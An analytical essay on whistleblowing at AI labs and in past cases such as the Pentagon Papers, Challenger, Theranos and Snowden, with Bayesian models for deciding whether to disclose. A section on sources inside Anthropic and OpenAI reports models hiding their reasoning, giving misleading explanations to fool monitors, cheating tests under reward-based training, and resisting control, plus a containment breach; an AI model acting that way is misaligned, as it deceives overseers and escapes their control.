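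On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get more access than most evaluators have had, including to unreleased models and training data. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

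But the assessors' tasks are narrow and short. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessors has to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers object that the terms make it easy for the company to keep embarrassing things hidden.

The terms also limit what employees can tell the assessors. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring a second source sensibly guards against mistakes, but involving the company first removes the confidentiality that a frightened employee would need.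 OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

On the day of the announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The suit is about the breach, not the dismissals, but a court could order the company to produce records relevant to the employees' warnings and the executives' replies.

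### Two dozen sources at two labs

On 24 November 2026, Axios published the broadest set of claims yet, from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said some unreleased models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

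The sources blamed a training method that rewards models for passing tests and can teach them to cheat. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the labs to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even at a cost. In their replies, neither company confirmed or denied the sources' claims about particular tests. Pachocki had already said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was getting worse, which supports the sources' general account. Confirming the claim that models invent explanations to fool their monitors would require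 test records that outsiders have not seen.

Two dozen sources are better than one, but they may not be independent. If twenty of them heard about the same alarming test from the same colleague, they add little to what that colleague knew. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. Axios did include people who thought the problem solvable, which counts in the article's favour.

Casar responded that the public should hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said Congress should not wait until the new year. Hearings could establish who saw which result if the committee heard the technical evidence in private.

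### Warnings with little private information

Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman conceded that the company had more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. OpenAI could have answered the complaint about computing power with figures, but the rest was a judgment about priorities. John Schulman, a co-founder who also worked on making models follow human intentions, left for Anthropic that August. But according to 24 Kanal, he said that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in such research.

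The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 mainly asked for rule changes. Its signers wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, provide anonymous reporting channels, and tolerate open criticism by staff. Their most ambitious request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) covered the letter as a call for protection against retaliation. OpenAI answered that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

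Some of these requests later became part of company policy and state law, though other campaigners were asking for the same things. The request to protect publication mostly did not, and OpenAI's 2026 policy still treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

More employees gave public warnings in 2026, from Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig in February to Jacob Coxon in September and David Robinson in October. Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. He also wrote that he had often seen how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions, but he named no incident. Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in *The New York Times* that people had confided their fears and beliefs to the chatbot, and that advertising built on these conversations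 could manipulate them. OpenAI had already announced the advertisements and promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, so readers could weigh most of her argument without inside knowledge.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic days after METR published its findings about the Hugging Face attack, which he said had shaken him. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a real chance of wiping out humanity. Within two weeks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed.

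Coxon's warning spread widely, but it's hard to say how much it changed. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also wrote publicly that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) links Amodei's essay to Hubinger rather than to Coxon. METR's report had come before any of the September warnings, and OpenAI had authorised that disclosure.

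### How the curse affects opinions and evidence

Publishing an opinion seldom does irreversible harm. Altman and Schulman could answer Leike, and no rival learned how to build anything from Sharma's letter. Companies and lawmakers can also ignore a warning, so the person who publishes it does not decide the matter for everyone. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a weak reason for an employee to keep an opinion private.

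It is a stronger reason for readers to be careful about what they conclude. Anyone at a lab can form a view of whether AI will end in disaster, so thousands of people could publish a warning, and the most alarmed are the most likely to do so. A reader who hears only from those people will overestimate the danger, even if those people are honest and well informed.

A few vivid resignations are weaker evidence of exceptional danger than they seem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.2% chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is ordinary, and a 0.6% chance if it is exceptional. Readers should then expect about two warnings if the danger is ordinary and six if it is exceptional. If they initially thought the two cases equally likely, four warnings should raise their estimate of the chance that the danger is exceptional from 50% to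 only about 60%.

Counting how many employees hold a view is more informative than hearing from a few outspoken ones. Wang, who signed the July letter, estimated that its nearly 1,400 signers made up 8% to 10% of the staff at the leading labs. An anonymous survey would be more informative still, because those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter.

Evidence such as a genuine test record is no less reliable because the most alarmed employee released it. The employee may have left out other records, but an investigator can ask for them. The unilateralist's curse matters more for the decision to disclose, because disclosure is harder to undo and may spread a dangerous method or give a rival an advantage.

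The two often come together, as when Leike combined a complaint about priorities with a claim about computing power. An insider's opinion may also rest on evidence that a confidentiality agreement bars them from publishing. Readers cannot check that evidence, but a regulator or an outside evaluator may be able to. An employee who wants others to believe a warning should therefore look for someone who can examine the reasons for it.

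### The cases together

| Case | Told to | Confirmed? | What happened to the person | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Murati on Altman, 2023 | Board | No published finding on each accusation | Both left in 2024 | Altman lost his job for five days, and most of the directors left |
| Aschenbrenner on security, 2024 | Board | Partly supported by news of a hack | Dismissed, for disputed reasons | Unclear |
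| Balaji on copyright, 2024 | Press and public | Facts largely agreed, law disputed | Had already left, died in November 2024 | Unclear |
| Twelve former staff on restructuring, 2025 | Court | OpenAI's promises to staff not fully tested | Had already left | The non-profit kept control, for several reasons |
| Safety executive on "adult mode", 2026 | Colleagues and managers | No independent finding | Dismissed, for disputed reasons | Unclear |
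| Two employees on monitoring, 2026 | Executives, later the press | Strongly supported by the breach | Not named | Nothing before the breach |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | In dispute | OpenAI has not published its evidence | Dismissed, for disputed reasons | Questions from Congress |
| Axios's sources, 2026 | Press | General trend supported, test claims unconfirmed | Not named | Calls for hearings |
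| Leike, 2024 | Public | Mostly opinion | Joined Anthropic | Unclear |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Public | Restrictive contracts confirmed | Six stayed anonymous | Some requests entered law and policy |
| Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon, 2026 | Public | Mostly opinion | Resigned | A wider debate after Coxon left |

### Error, harm and effect

No independent investigator has publicly found the central claim in any of these cases to be false, but hardly any of the cases were independently investigated. The two employees' warning about monitoring came closest to being properly tested, and events supported it. Sutskever's memo came closest to a documented mistake, because he relied on claims he could have checked. We cannot calculate a substantiation rate from these cases to replace the rough starting estimate of one half.

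None of the disclosures in the table is known to have included a dangerous method or a model's weights. The story about Astra may have done more damage, though its source remains unknown. If the story was accurate, rivals learned from it that a less visible way of reasoning makes models stronger. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. The three researchers and Pachocki all feared a race towards such models. More of the visible harm has fallen on the people who spoke. Five of those in the table lost their jobs, though OpenAI denies that any of them did so for raising concerns.

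The clearest changes followed claims that outsiders could check. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements within weeks after the documents were published, whereas the warnings about catastrophe mainly affected what executives said. Statements can lead to action later, but by December 2026 the most concrete results of Altman's September promise were narrow pilot projects.

All of this comes from cases that became public. The table leaves out concerns that managers quietly resolved, which could make insiders look less effective than they are. It also leaves out false claims that reporters looked into and dropped, which could make insiders look more accurate than they are.

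The table is also mostly about OpenAI. The company may have treated its critics worse than other labs did, but it also gets more press attention and has many former employees who know each other. It has also let staff criticise it in public. Zvi records that Korbak, before his dismissal, posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Google DeepMind does not appear in the table, and outsiders can't tell whether its employees have had less to disclose or have been less willing to disclose it.

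## Past leaks and warnings judged in hindsight

Most disclosures from AI labs are too recent for a settled verdict. Older cases from government and industry have left court records, official inquiries and, in some instances, decades of historians' work. Five questions help to compare them:

- Was the claim true?
- Could people inside the organisation have settled the matter?
- Did the person release only what the claim needed?
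- What harm followed?
- What changed?

A person can largely answer the questions about truth, insiders and limits before disclosing anything. The harm and change that follow a disclosure depend partly on luck, so they count for or against the person's choice only as far as the person could have foreseen them.

### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, commissioned a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. It filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. Daniel Ellsberg had written part of it. He read the whole study in 1969 at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Pentagon, and decided that the public should see it. *The New York Times* began publishing it in June 1971.

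According to Kobrick (2019), in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, readers of the Papers learned that the United States had secretly raided North Vietnam for months before Congress authorised a wider war in August 1964. They also learned that by September President Johnson's administration had concluded that it would have to bomb the North, while Johnson campaigned for re-election as the candidate of restraint. These facts came from the government's own records, so the argument has been about what they mean. Schoenfeld (2010), in *Rethinking the Pentagon Papers*, writes that presidents who described a failing war as going well were arguably showing leadership, though that leadership failed.

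Ellsberg first tried people with authority. He urged Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to read the study, and approached three senators. A senator can reveal secrets in a Senate speech without risking prosecution, but all three declined. An aide to Senator William Fulbright, one of the three, explained that the government might stop giving classified material to the entire Senate. Schoenfeld thinks Ellsberg, who was unelected, should have stopped once elected politicians refused. The objection is serious, but voters had chosen Johnson in 1964 without knowing what he planned, and could not hold him to account for decisions he had hidden.

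The release was far larger than necessary to support the claim, but it contained nothing more recent than 1968, and four volumes on peace negotiations stayed secret at first. University of Texas Press notes that Ellsberg conceded these volumes were especially sensitive. Ellsberg did not fully control the release of the others. The Intercept (2023) reports that Neil Sheehan, the *Times* reporter who obtained the papers, had lied to him.

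Erwin Griswold, the government's lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case, gave the Supreme Court a secret brief listing 11 items whose publication, he said, would do irreparable damage (National Security Archive, *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*). In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), six of the nine justices held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a ban on publication, though two of those six still expected real damage (National Security Archive, *The Pentagon Papers*). In 1989 Griswold wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security from the publication." His admission is more persuasive because he had argued the opposite in court. Schoenfeld agrees about security, but thinks the leak embarrassed American diplomats and showed other countries that Washington could not keep secrets.

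Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers probably did little to end the Vietnam War. A month before publication, 68% of Americans already wanted to withdraw by the end of the year, and in 1972 they re-elected President Nixon by a landslide over a candidate who promised immediate withdrawal. Mel Gurtov, who had helped write the study, testified for Ellsberg that all the important information was already public. If he was right, the leak could do less harm, but it also revealed less.

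The leak's largest effect came from Nixon's reaction. His aides set up a secret unit, the "Plumbers", which broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. A judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg in May 1973 because of this and other government misconduct. Two members of the same unit had planned the Watergate burglary, and Nixon's attempt to cover up the White House's role led to his resignation. Ellsberg could not have foreseen any of this, so it doesn't justify his decision. A better justification is that he had read the documents, knew how old they were, and had already tried going through Congress.

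### The warning before Challenger

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. In a July 1985 memo, he warned a vice-president that faulty seals in the rocket joints could kill a crew. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly says that his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that few people saw it.

On 27 January 1986, the night before the shuttle Challenger was due to fly, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the boosters' seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was for the twenties, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals and let hot gas escape. The worst earlier leak had occurred on the 53°F flight, but there had also been one at 75°F. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, one of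 the engineers, to quantify the risk, he could not, as he later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

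Insiders could have resolved the Challenger dispute without going public. In 1987 Boisjoly said he had no regrets, because he had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. But the NASA managers on the call did not pass the objection upward. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had never heard of it. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known about the seals. A call to him might have saved the crew, since a newspaper could hardly have helped overnight.

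Heeding the warning would at worst have delayed the launch, for which Thiokol faced a possible $10 million penalty. The warning changed nothing until after the disaster. The Public's Radio describes how Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, interrupted a closed hearing to say that Thiokol had advised against launching. The company demoted him, then relented when members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, and he led the redesign of the joints. NASA also changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again found barriers that had blocked safety information and dissent.

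### Theranos

Theranos, a California start-up, claimed it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two young employees, saw its devices give unreliable results and its staff discard inconvenient quality-control data. Both reported these problems internally. Shultz emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and received a scornful reply from her deputy. He also told his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the company's board, but his grandfather sided with Holmes.

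Both left in 2014. Tyler Shultz became a source for John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*, whose first article appeared in October 2015. A few weeks before that, Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and in 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's licence. Theranos threw out two years of results from its own devices.

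Inspectors could confirm the claim without publishing how the devices worked, so the disclosure hardly endangered anyone. The whistleblowers themselves suffered. Company lawyers accused Tyler Shultz of revealing trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges of defrauding patients. That acquittal does not mean the tests worked, because the jury was deciding whether she had committed fraud against patients, not whether the laboratory was safe, which was for the inspectors to decide.

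### Facebook and Twitter

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook did not deny that the research was real, but replied that girls who struggled with other problems, such as loneliness, more often said Instagram helped.

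Haugen proved what Facebook knew, but that did not establish that Instagram harms teenagers. In 2023, the US National Academies reviewed the wider research and did not find that it showed social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Facebook's managers already had the documents Haugen disclosed, so another internal memo would have told them little, but outsiders could not have learned of the company's research without a disclosure.

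Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within weeks of the disclosure, and in 2023 more than 40 states sued the company. But the disclosure also led Facebook to close some internal discussion groups to most staff, which made it harder for employees to learn from each other's research.

Twitter dismissed its head of security, Peiter Zatko, in January 2022, and that July he complained to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. He alleged that about half the staff could reach sensitive systems and that foreign governments had placed agents inside the company. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. That August, a jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as a Saudi agent, which supported the general worry about foreign agents. But no authority appears to have published a finding on most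 of Zatko's allegations, even though he took them to agencies that could have settled them. Going to officials also did not keep his complaint confidential, because it reached the press through Congress. Elon Musk then cited it when he tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter.

### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge collection of secret files. The best-known programme they revealed collected records of most Americans' phone calls, but not their content. Courts and oversight bodies have since examined his main claims more closely than those of almost any other leaker.

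Later official findings largely support Snowden on the bulk collection of phone records. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. It could not identify a single case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and another court found it unlawful in 2020. But the watchdog judged the core of a second programme Snowden had revealed, which targeted foreigners' internet messages, to be lawful and valuable.

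Before Snowden's leak, a secret court had repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records after hearing only the government's side. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues say that years of internal complaints about surveillance had failed, and that the FBI had acted against some of the people who complained. They credit the leak with prompting President Obama to set up a review group. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection programme.

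The harm is much harder to judge. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden had done tremendous damage, and that most of the files he took concerned military and intelligence work unrelated to Americans' privacy. But the committee kept most of its evidence secret, and the leak had embarrassed the agencies it oversees. The charge that he took too much does not depend on that evidence, because a few documents would have exposed the phone programme, and nobody could carefully read a collection that size before handing it over.

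### Atomic secrets, agents' names and hacking tools

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists on the American atomic bomb project, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1944 and 1945. Neither was exposing misconduct. Fuchs was a communist, and Hall, who was 19 when he began, said later that he had feared an American monopoly. The physicist Niels Bohr, one of several other scientists who shared that fear, asked both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the bomb, but could not persuade them.

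The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American design in 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved it a year or two. Hall's defenders argue that a balance of power kept the United States from using the bomb again, but nobody can test this claim. Stalin's government also gained the weapon without public debate in any country. Thousands of people worked at the laboratory, and it took only a few who trusted their own judgment to give the design away. Because Fuchs and Hall did not coordinate, Soviet scientists could check one man's information against the other's.

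Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, exposed misconduct in a 1975 book that described the agency's support for repressive governments in Latin America, but the book also named about 250 alleged officers and agents. That December, gunmen in Athens murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief, whom a magazine connected with Agee had named. The link between Agee and the murder is weak, because a local newspaper had also published Welch's name and an East German book had listed him years before. But publishing names was foreseeably dangerous and added little to Agee's complaint. The same year, a Senate committee exposed CIA assassination plots but withheld some officers' names.

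The Vault 7 leak of 2017 was the least justified. WikiLeaks published thousands of pages on the CIA's hacking tools, which Joshua Schulte, a software engineer, had stolen from the agency. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge after a workplace dispute. The documents were genuine but revealed no clear crime, since spying abroad is the CIA's job. The leak forced the agency to abandon tools and operations. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. The leak still did some good. Cisco, which makes network equipment, used the documents to find a flaw in more than 300 of its products. The CIA's own inquiry found the agency's security so poor that it might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files.

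### Why the cases give no success rate

The share of these cases that turned out well is not a meaningful success rate, because cases become famous for reasons connected with how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 people make disclosures and half of them do more good than harm. If 10% of the good disclosures and 2% of the harmful ones become famous, there will be 50 famous good ones and 10 famous harmful ones, and the success rate will look like 83% instead of 50%. Problems that were fixed quietly are also missing from the record, which biases the count the other way. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues call cases like Snowden's a tiny minority. The usual whistleblower works for a medium-sized business or a public body such as a hospital.

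People who decide to keep quiet are even harder to count. If an employee reads a secret file and correctly concludes that publishing it would be dangerous, historians have nothing to find. The same is true if the employee is wrong and the harm stays hidden.

*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, distorts the cases that do survive. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held. If each of the six joints had independently had a one-in-six chance of failing, Challenger would have survived about a third of the time, and Boisjoly would then have looked like an alarmist even with the same evidence. NASA had already waived a safety restriction on the seals for six flights in a row, and all six crews had returned safely. Anyone who had called a newspaper before one of those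 flights would have seemed mistaken.

Verdicts also change with politics. Opinions of Ellsberg tend to follow opinions of the war, and the judges who ruled on Snowden's revelations after 2013 worked in a country that was already arguing about them. New evidence can also change verdicts, and the American government did not release the decoded Soviet messages that identified Hall until 1995. Some verdicts remain uncertain for decades. Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was perhaps still too soon to judge Joseph Rotblat's decision to share his fears of a German bomb in 1939. They were more confident in judging Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague of them.

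### What recurs

| Case | Was it true? | Could insiders have settled it? | Limited release? | Harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | Yes | He tried, and they declined | Partly | Mainly diplomatic | Press law, and indirectly Watergate |
| Boisjoly | Yes | Yes, if senior officials had heard | Yes | None | Nothing before the launch |
| Shultz and Cheung | Yes | Not under Holmes | Yes | None known | The laboratory lost its licence |
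| Haugen | Documents yes, meaning disputed | They already had the research | No | Less openness inside Facebook | A product paused, lawsuits |
| Zatko | Mostly untested | He says he tried | Mostly | Little known | Unclear |
| Snowden | Yes on phone records | A secret court had approved it | No | Disputed, evidence secret | Bulk phone collection ended |
| Fuchs and Hall | Data accurate, no misconduct | Bohr tried lawfully and failed | No | An earlier Soviet bomb | The American monopoly ended sooner |
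| Agee | Broadly | Congress investigated that year | No | Officers exposed | A law against naming agents |
| Schulte | Yes, but no clear misconduct | No complaint to settle | No | Tools and operations lost | Some flaws fixed |

Outsiders could usually check the evidence in the cases people now view favorably. Inspectors could visit the Theranos laboratory, and the Pentagon Papers were official records. But the CIA documents Joshua Schulte leaked were just as genuine, so accurate evidence is not enough to justify a leak if it shows nothing the public needs to know.

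The admired whistleblowers also tended to raise their concerns with someone in authority before going further. This did not always work. Boisjoly raised the alarm six months early and argued again on the last night, but lost. Skipping this step does not always discredit a whistleblower, either. Critics of Snowden say he never properly used internal channels, but two appeals courts later agreed with him about the phone programme.

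These whistleblowers also tended to limit what they released. Cheung described bad laboratory practice without revealing a design, and Ellsberg accepted that some volumes were too sensitive to release. Haugen is a partial exception, because she took far more than any one claim required and most of the public still seems to have regarded her disclosure as useful. But her documents contained embarrassing research, not details of weapons or the names of secret agents.

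When people judge a past leak harshly, it most often revealed a dangerous capability or a list of names that the complaint did not need. Vault 7 is the clearest example, though Cisco's customers did benefit from it. These leaks also often went to a recipient, such as a foreign intelligence service, that could use the information but not correct any wrong. Bohr's proposal is a counterexample, because telling the Soviets openly that the bomb existed, with the approval of elected leaders, might have been wise even though secretly passing them the design was not.

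Resentment appears in some of the worst cases, including Schulte's, and in one of the most admired. Mark Felt, the Watergate source inside the FBI, had wanted to run the bureau and Nixon had passed him over, but the information he leaked was accurate.

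## Putting the tests together on one case

Philosophers and judges have published several lists of conditions for a justified disclosure. Most agree that the information must matter to the public and that the person should usually try a confidential route first. They disagree about motive, how soon someone may go public, and how to treat people who turn out to be wrong.

### The published criteria

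Many later writers start from the business ethicist Richard De George's conditions for whistleblowing. The organisation's product or policy must threaten serious and considerable harm, according to TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* The employee must first tell their immediate supervisor and, if that achieves nothing, go up the hierarchy, as far as the board if necessary. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* adds his condition that the employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.

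In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis argues that conditions like these fit real cases badly, because whistleblowers often reveal wrongs that did no such harm, or fail to prevent the harm. He instead bases the duty to disclose on complicity, so members of an organisation should reveal its serious wrongdoing if they would otherwise share in it. On this view, someone who helped write a false safety report has a reason to correct it even if nobody gets hurt.

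Kumar and Santoro set conditions on the message, the intent and the subject. The message must be informative to its audience, contain nothing the whistleblower knows to be false, and rest on adequate evidence. To judge intent, they suggest a "harm test", which people pass if they expect to lose more from the disclosure than they gain. The subject must be of public interest, such as an injustice hidden from the people it affects. Oddly, legal protection makes the harm test harder to pass, because it reduces what a whistleblower expects to lose. Kumar and Santoro accept that the test is not enough by itself.

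Candice Delmas and Eric Boot write about state secrets. Delmas would allow a leak if it reveals serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to debate, and if the leaker has tried lawful routes or has reason to think them useless, and takes serious precautions against harm. Boot's conditions are similar, but he starts from the view that such leaks are wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. In his view, the leaker breaks a promise, neglects job duties, and makes a decision that belongs to elected officials. Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, replies that one could just as well presume whistleblowing is right, and that both presumptions are mistaken.

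Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, also denies that anyone has a right to make a misguided disclosure, because the harm can be too great. During the Second World War, Morton Seligman showed a journalist decoded Japanese naval messages. The *Chicago Tribune* then printed details of Japan's battle plans, which could have revealed that the Americans had broken the code, though the Japanese never noticed. Boot would still protect some people who turn out to be wrong, if a reasonable person would also have believed the information showed grave wrongdoing. Otherwise, he argues, people with accurate information would stay silent for fear of being wrong.

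In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights set six criteria for deciding when a state may punish someone for a disclosure. Yurttaguel (2024) lists them as the channel the person used, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the person's good faith, the damage to the employer, and the severity of the punishment.

The court revised them after Raphaël Halet gave a journalist his employer's confidential documents about the tax practices of multinational companies. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000. A smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights at first ruled against him, stressing that the documents contained no essential, new and previously unknown information, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. The court overturned that ruling in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) and accepted that a disclosure can serve the public interest by adding to an existing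 debate. It also weighed more kinds of harm than Luxembourg's courts had, including data theft and harm to the employer's customers, but found the public interest outweighed them all. Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg*, notes that the court still considers internal reporting the best route in principle.

### Which criteria catch a mistake?

Some of these conditions can stop a person who is wrong. Others only show that the person is sincere, or limit the damage.

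| Condition | Who sets it | Can it catch the discloser's own error? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | De George, Kumar and Santoro | Yes, if someone impartial looks at it |
| Confidential or lawful routes first | De George, Delmas, Boot, the European court | Yes, if the recipient investigates and the person accepts a good answer |
| Authentic information | The European court | Partly, since a genuine document can be incomplete |
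| A belief that a reasonable person would share | Boot | Partly, since a reasonable person with the same gap in their knowledge would also be wrong |
| Good faith, or willingness to lose by it | The European court, Kumar and Santoro | No |
| Avoiding complicity | Davis | No, since people can feel complicit in a wrong that never happened |
| Precautions against harm | Delmas, Boot | No, but they make an error less costly |

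Delmas claims that the risks of deluded leaks are "next to null" if people try lawful routes and take precautions. This is too optimistic, because the person who wants to leak also decides whether the lawful routes are useless, and careful editing does not correct a false accusation.

None of these lists includes a condition about how many other people have the same evidence, although the unilateralist's curse depends on that number. Kumar and Santoro come closest. They think disclosure is a duty, not merely permissible, when nobody else has the information, which is also when the curse does not apply.

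### A missing test result

Suppose an evaluator at a large Californian lab tests whether a new model helps novices attack a simulated hospital network. Only 1 of 20 volunteers succeeds without the model, compared with 9 of 20 with it. The lab then releases the model and publishes a safety report stating that no test showed a meaningful increase in risk. Six colleagues know about the result: three teammates, an engineer who prepared the model for release, and two managers who approved the report.

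The unilateralist's curse applies, because any of the seven could send the result to a newspaper. But the managers have their own reasons for silence, and the three teammates rely on the same analysis, so the group probably amounts to about four independent judges. The highest of four unbiased estimates is on average about one standard deviation too high. If the evaluator is the most alarmed of the group, she should assume she overestimates the value of publication by about that much.

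Her evidence for the omission is excellent, since anyone can check the report. She is less sure that the result was still valid when the lab published. Someone may have repeated the test and found a fault in it, or fixed the problem before release. She puts the chance that the lab left out a valid result at 60%.

She then asks the engineer whether anyone repeated the test. She thinks that if there were an innocent explanation, there is an 80% chance he would know it and show her. He knows of none, so her confidence should rise from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%. If he had shown her a sound repeat of the test, she could have dropped the matter.

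As far as she knows, nobody else has reported the omission. The managers' silence is almost no evidence either way. She guesses that each of the other four had a 10% chance of reporting it if the result was valid and a 3% chance if it was not, so their silence lowers her confidence to about 85%. The engineer adds that he had assumed the board knew, so his silence was not a judgment against telling the board. Because all these probabilities are guesses, she rounds down to 80%.

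Before telling anyone, she removes the methods of attack and the names of uninvolved colleagues. Her complaint needs only the two success rates, the date the managers saw them, and the sentence in the report that the rates contradict. She skips the managers because she is accusing them. The lab's anonymous channel under California's SB 53 reports to the board, and her job makes her one of the employees the law covers.

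### Silence, the board, a regulator or the press

She can compare her choices with the earlier rule for reports to an investigator, written as a value:

Value = p × (tB − I) − (1 − p) × (eH + I)

As before, p is the chance that her claim is true. If it is true, t is the chance that the recipient acts on it and B is the good that results. If it is false, e is the chance that the recipient acts on it and H is the harm that results. I is the harm done either way. For the press, acting means publishing a story that has consequences. All the figures are invented. The regulator's B is lower than the others' because the regulator acts more slowly.

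| Recipient | t | e | B | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 50% | 5% | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Regulator | 70% | 5% | 80 | 200 | 10 |
| Press | 70% | 50% | 100 | 300 | 10 |

The press has a high e because a reporter can confirm that the test record is genuine but cannot make the lab reveal whether it repeated the test. With p at 80%, telling the board is worth 0.8 × (50 − 2) − 0.2 × (5 + 2), or 37. Staying silent counts as zero because the other values measure improvement over silence.

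| Choice | Claim 60% likely | Claim 80% likely | Claim 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell the board | 26 | 37 | 45 |
| Tell a regulator | 20 | 33 | 43 |
| Tell the press | −28 | 16 | 49 |

At 80%, every other option is better than silence, and going to the board is best. These values don't include what the evaluator herself might lose, which she has to weigh separately.

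### When the answer changes

The chance of being wrong matters most when deciding whether to tell the press. With these figures, telling the board is better than silence if the claim is at least 13% likely to be true, telling a regulator if it is at least 30% likely, and telling the press if it is at least 73% likely. At 95%, telling the press has a slightly higher value than telling the board.

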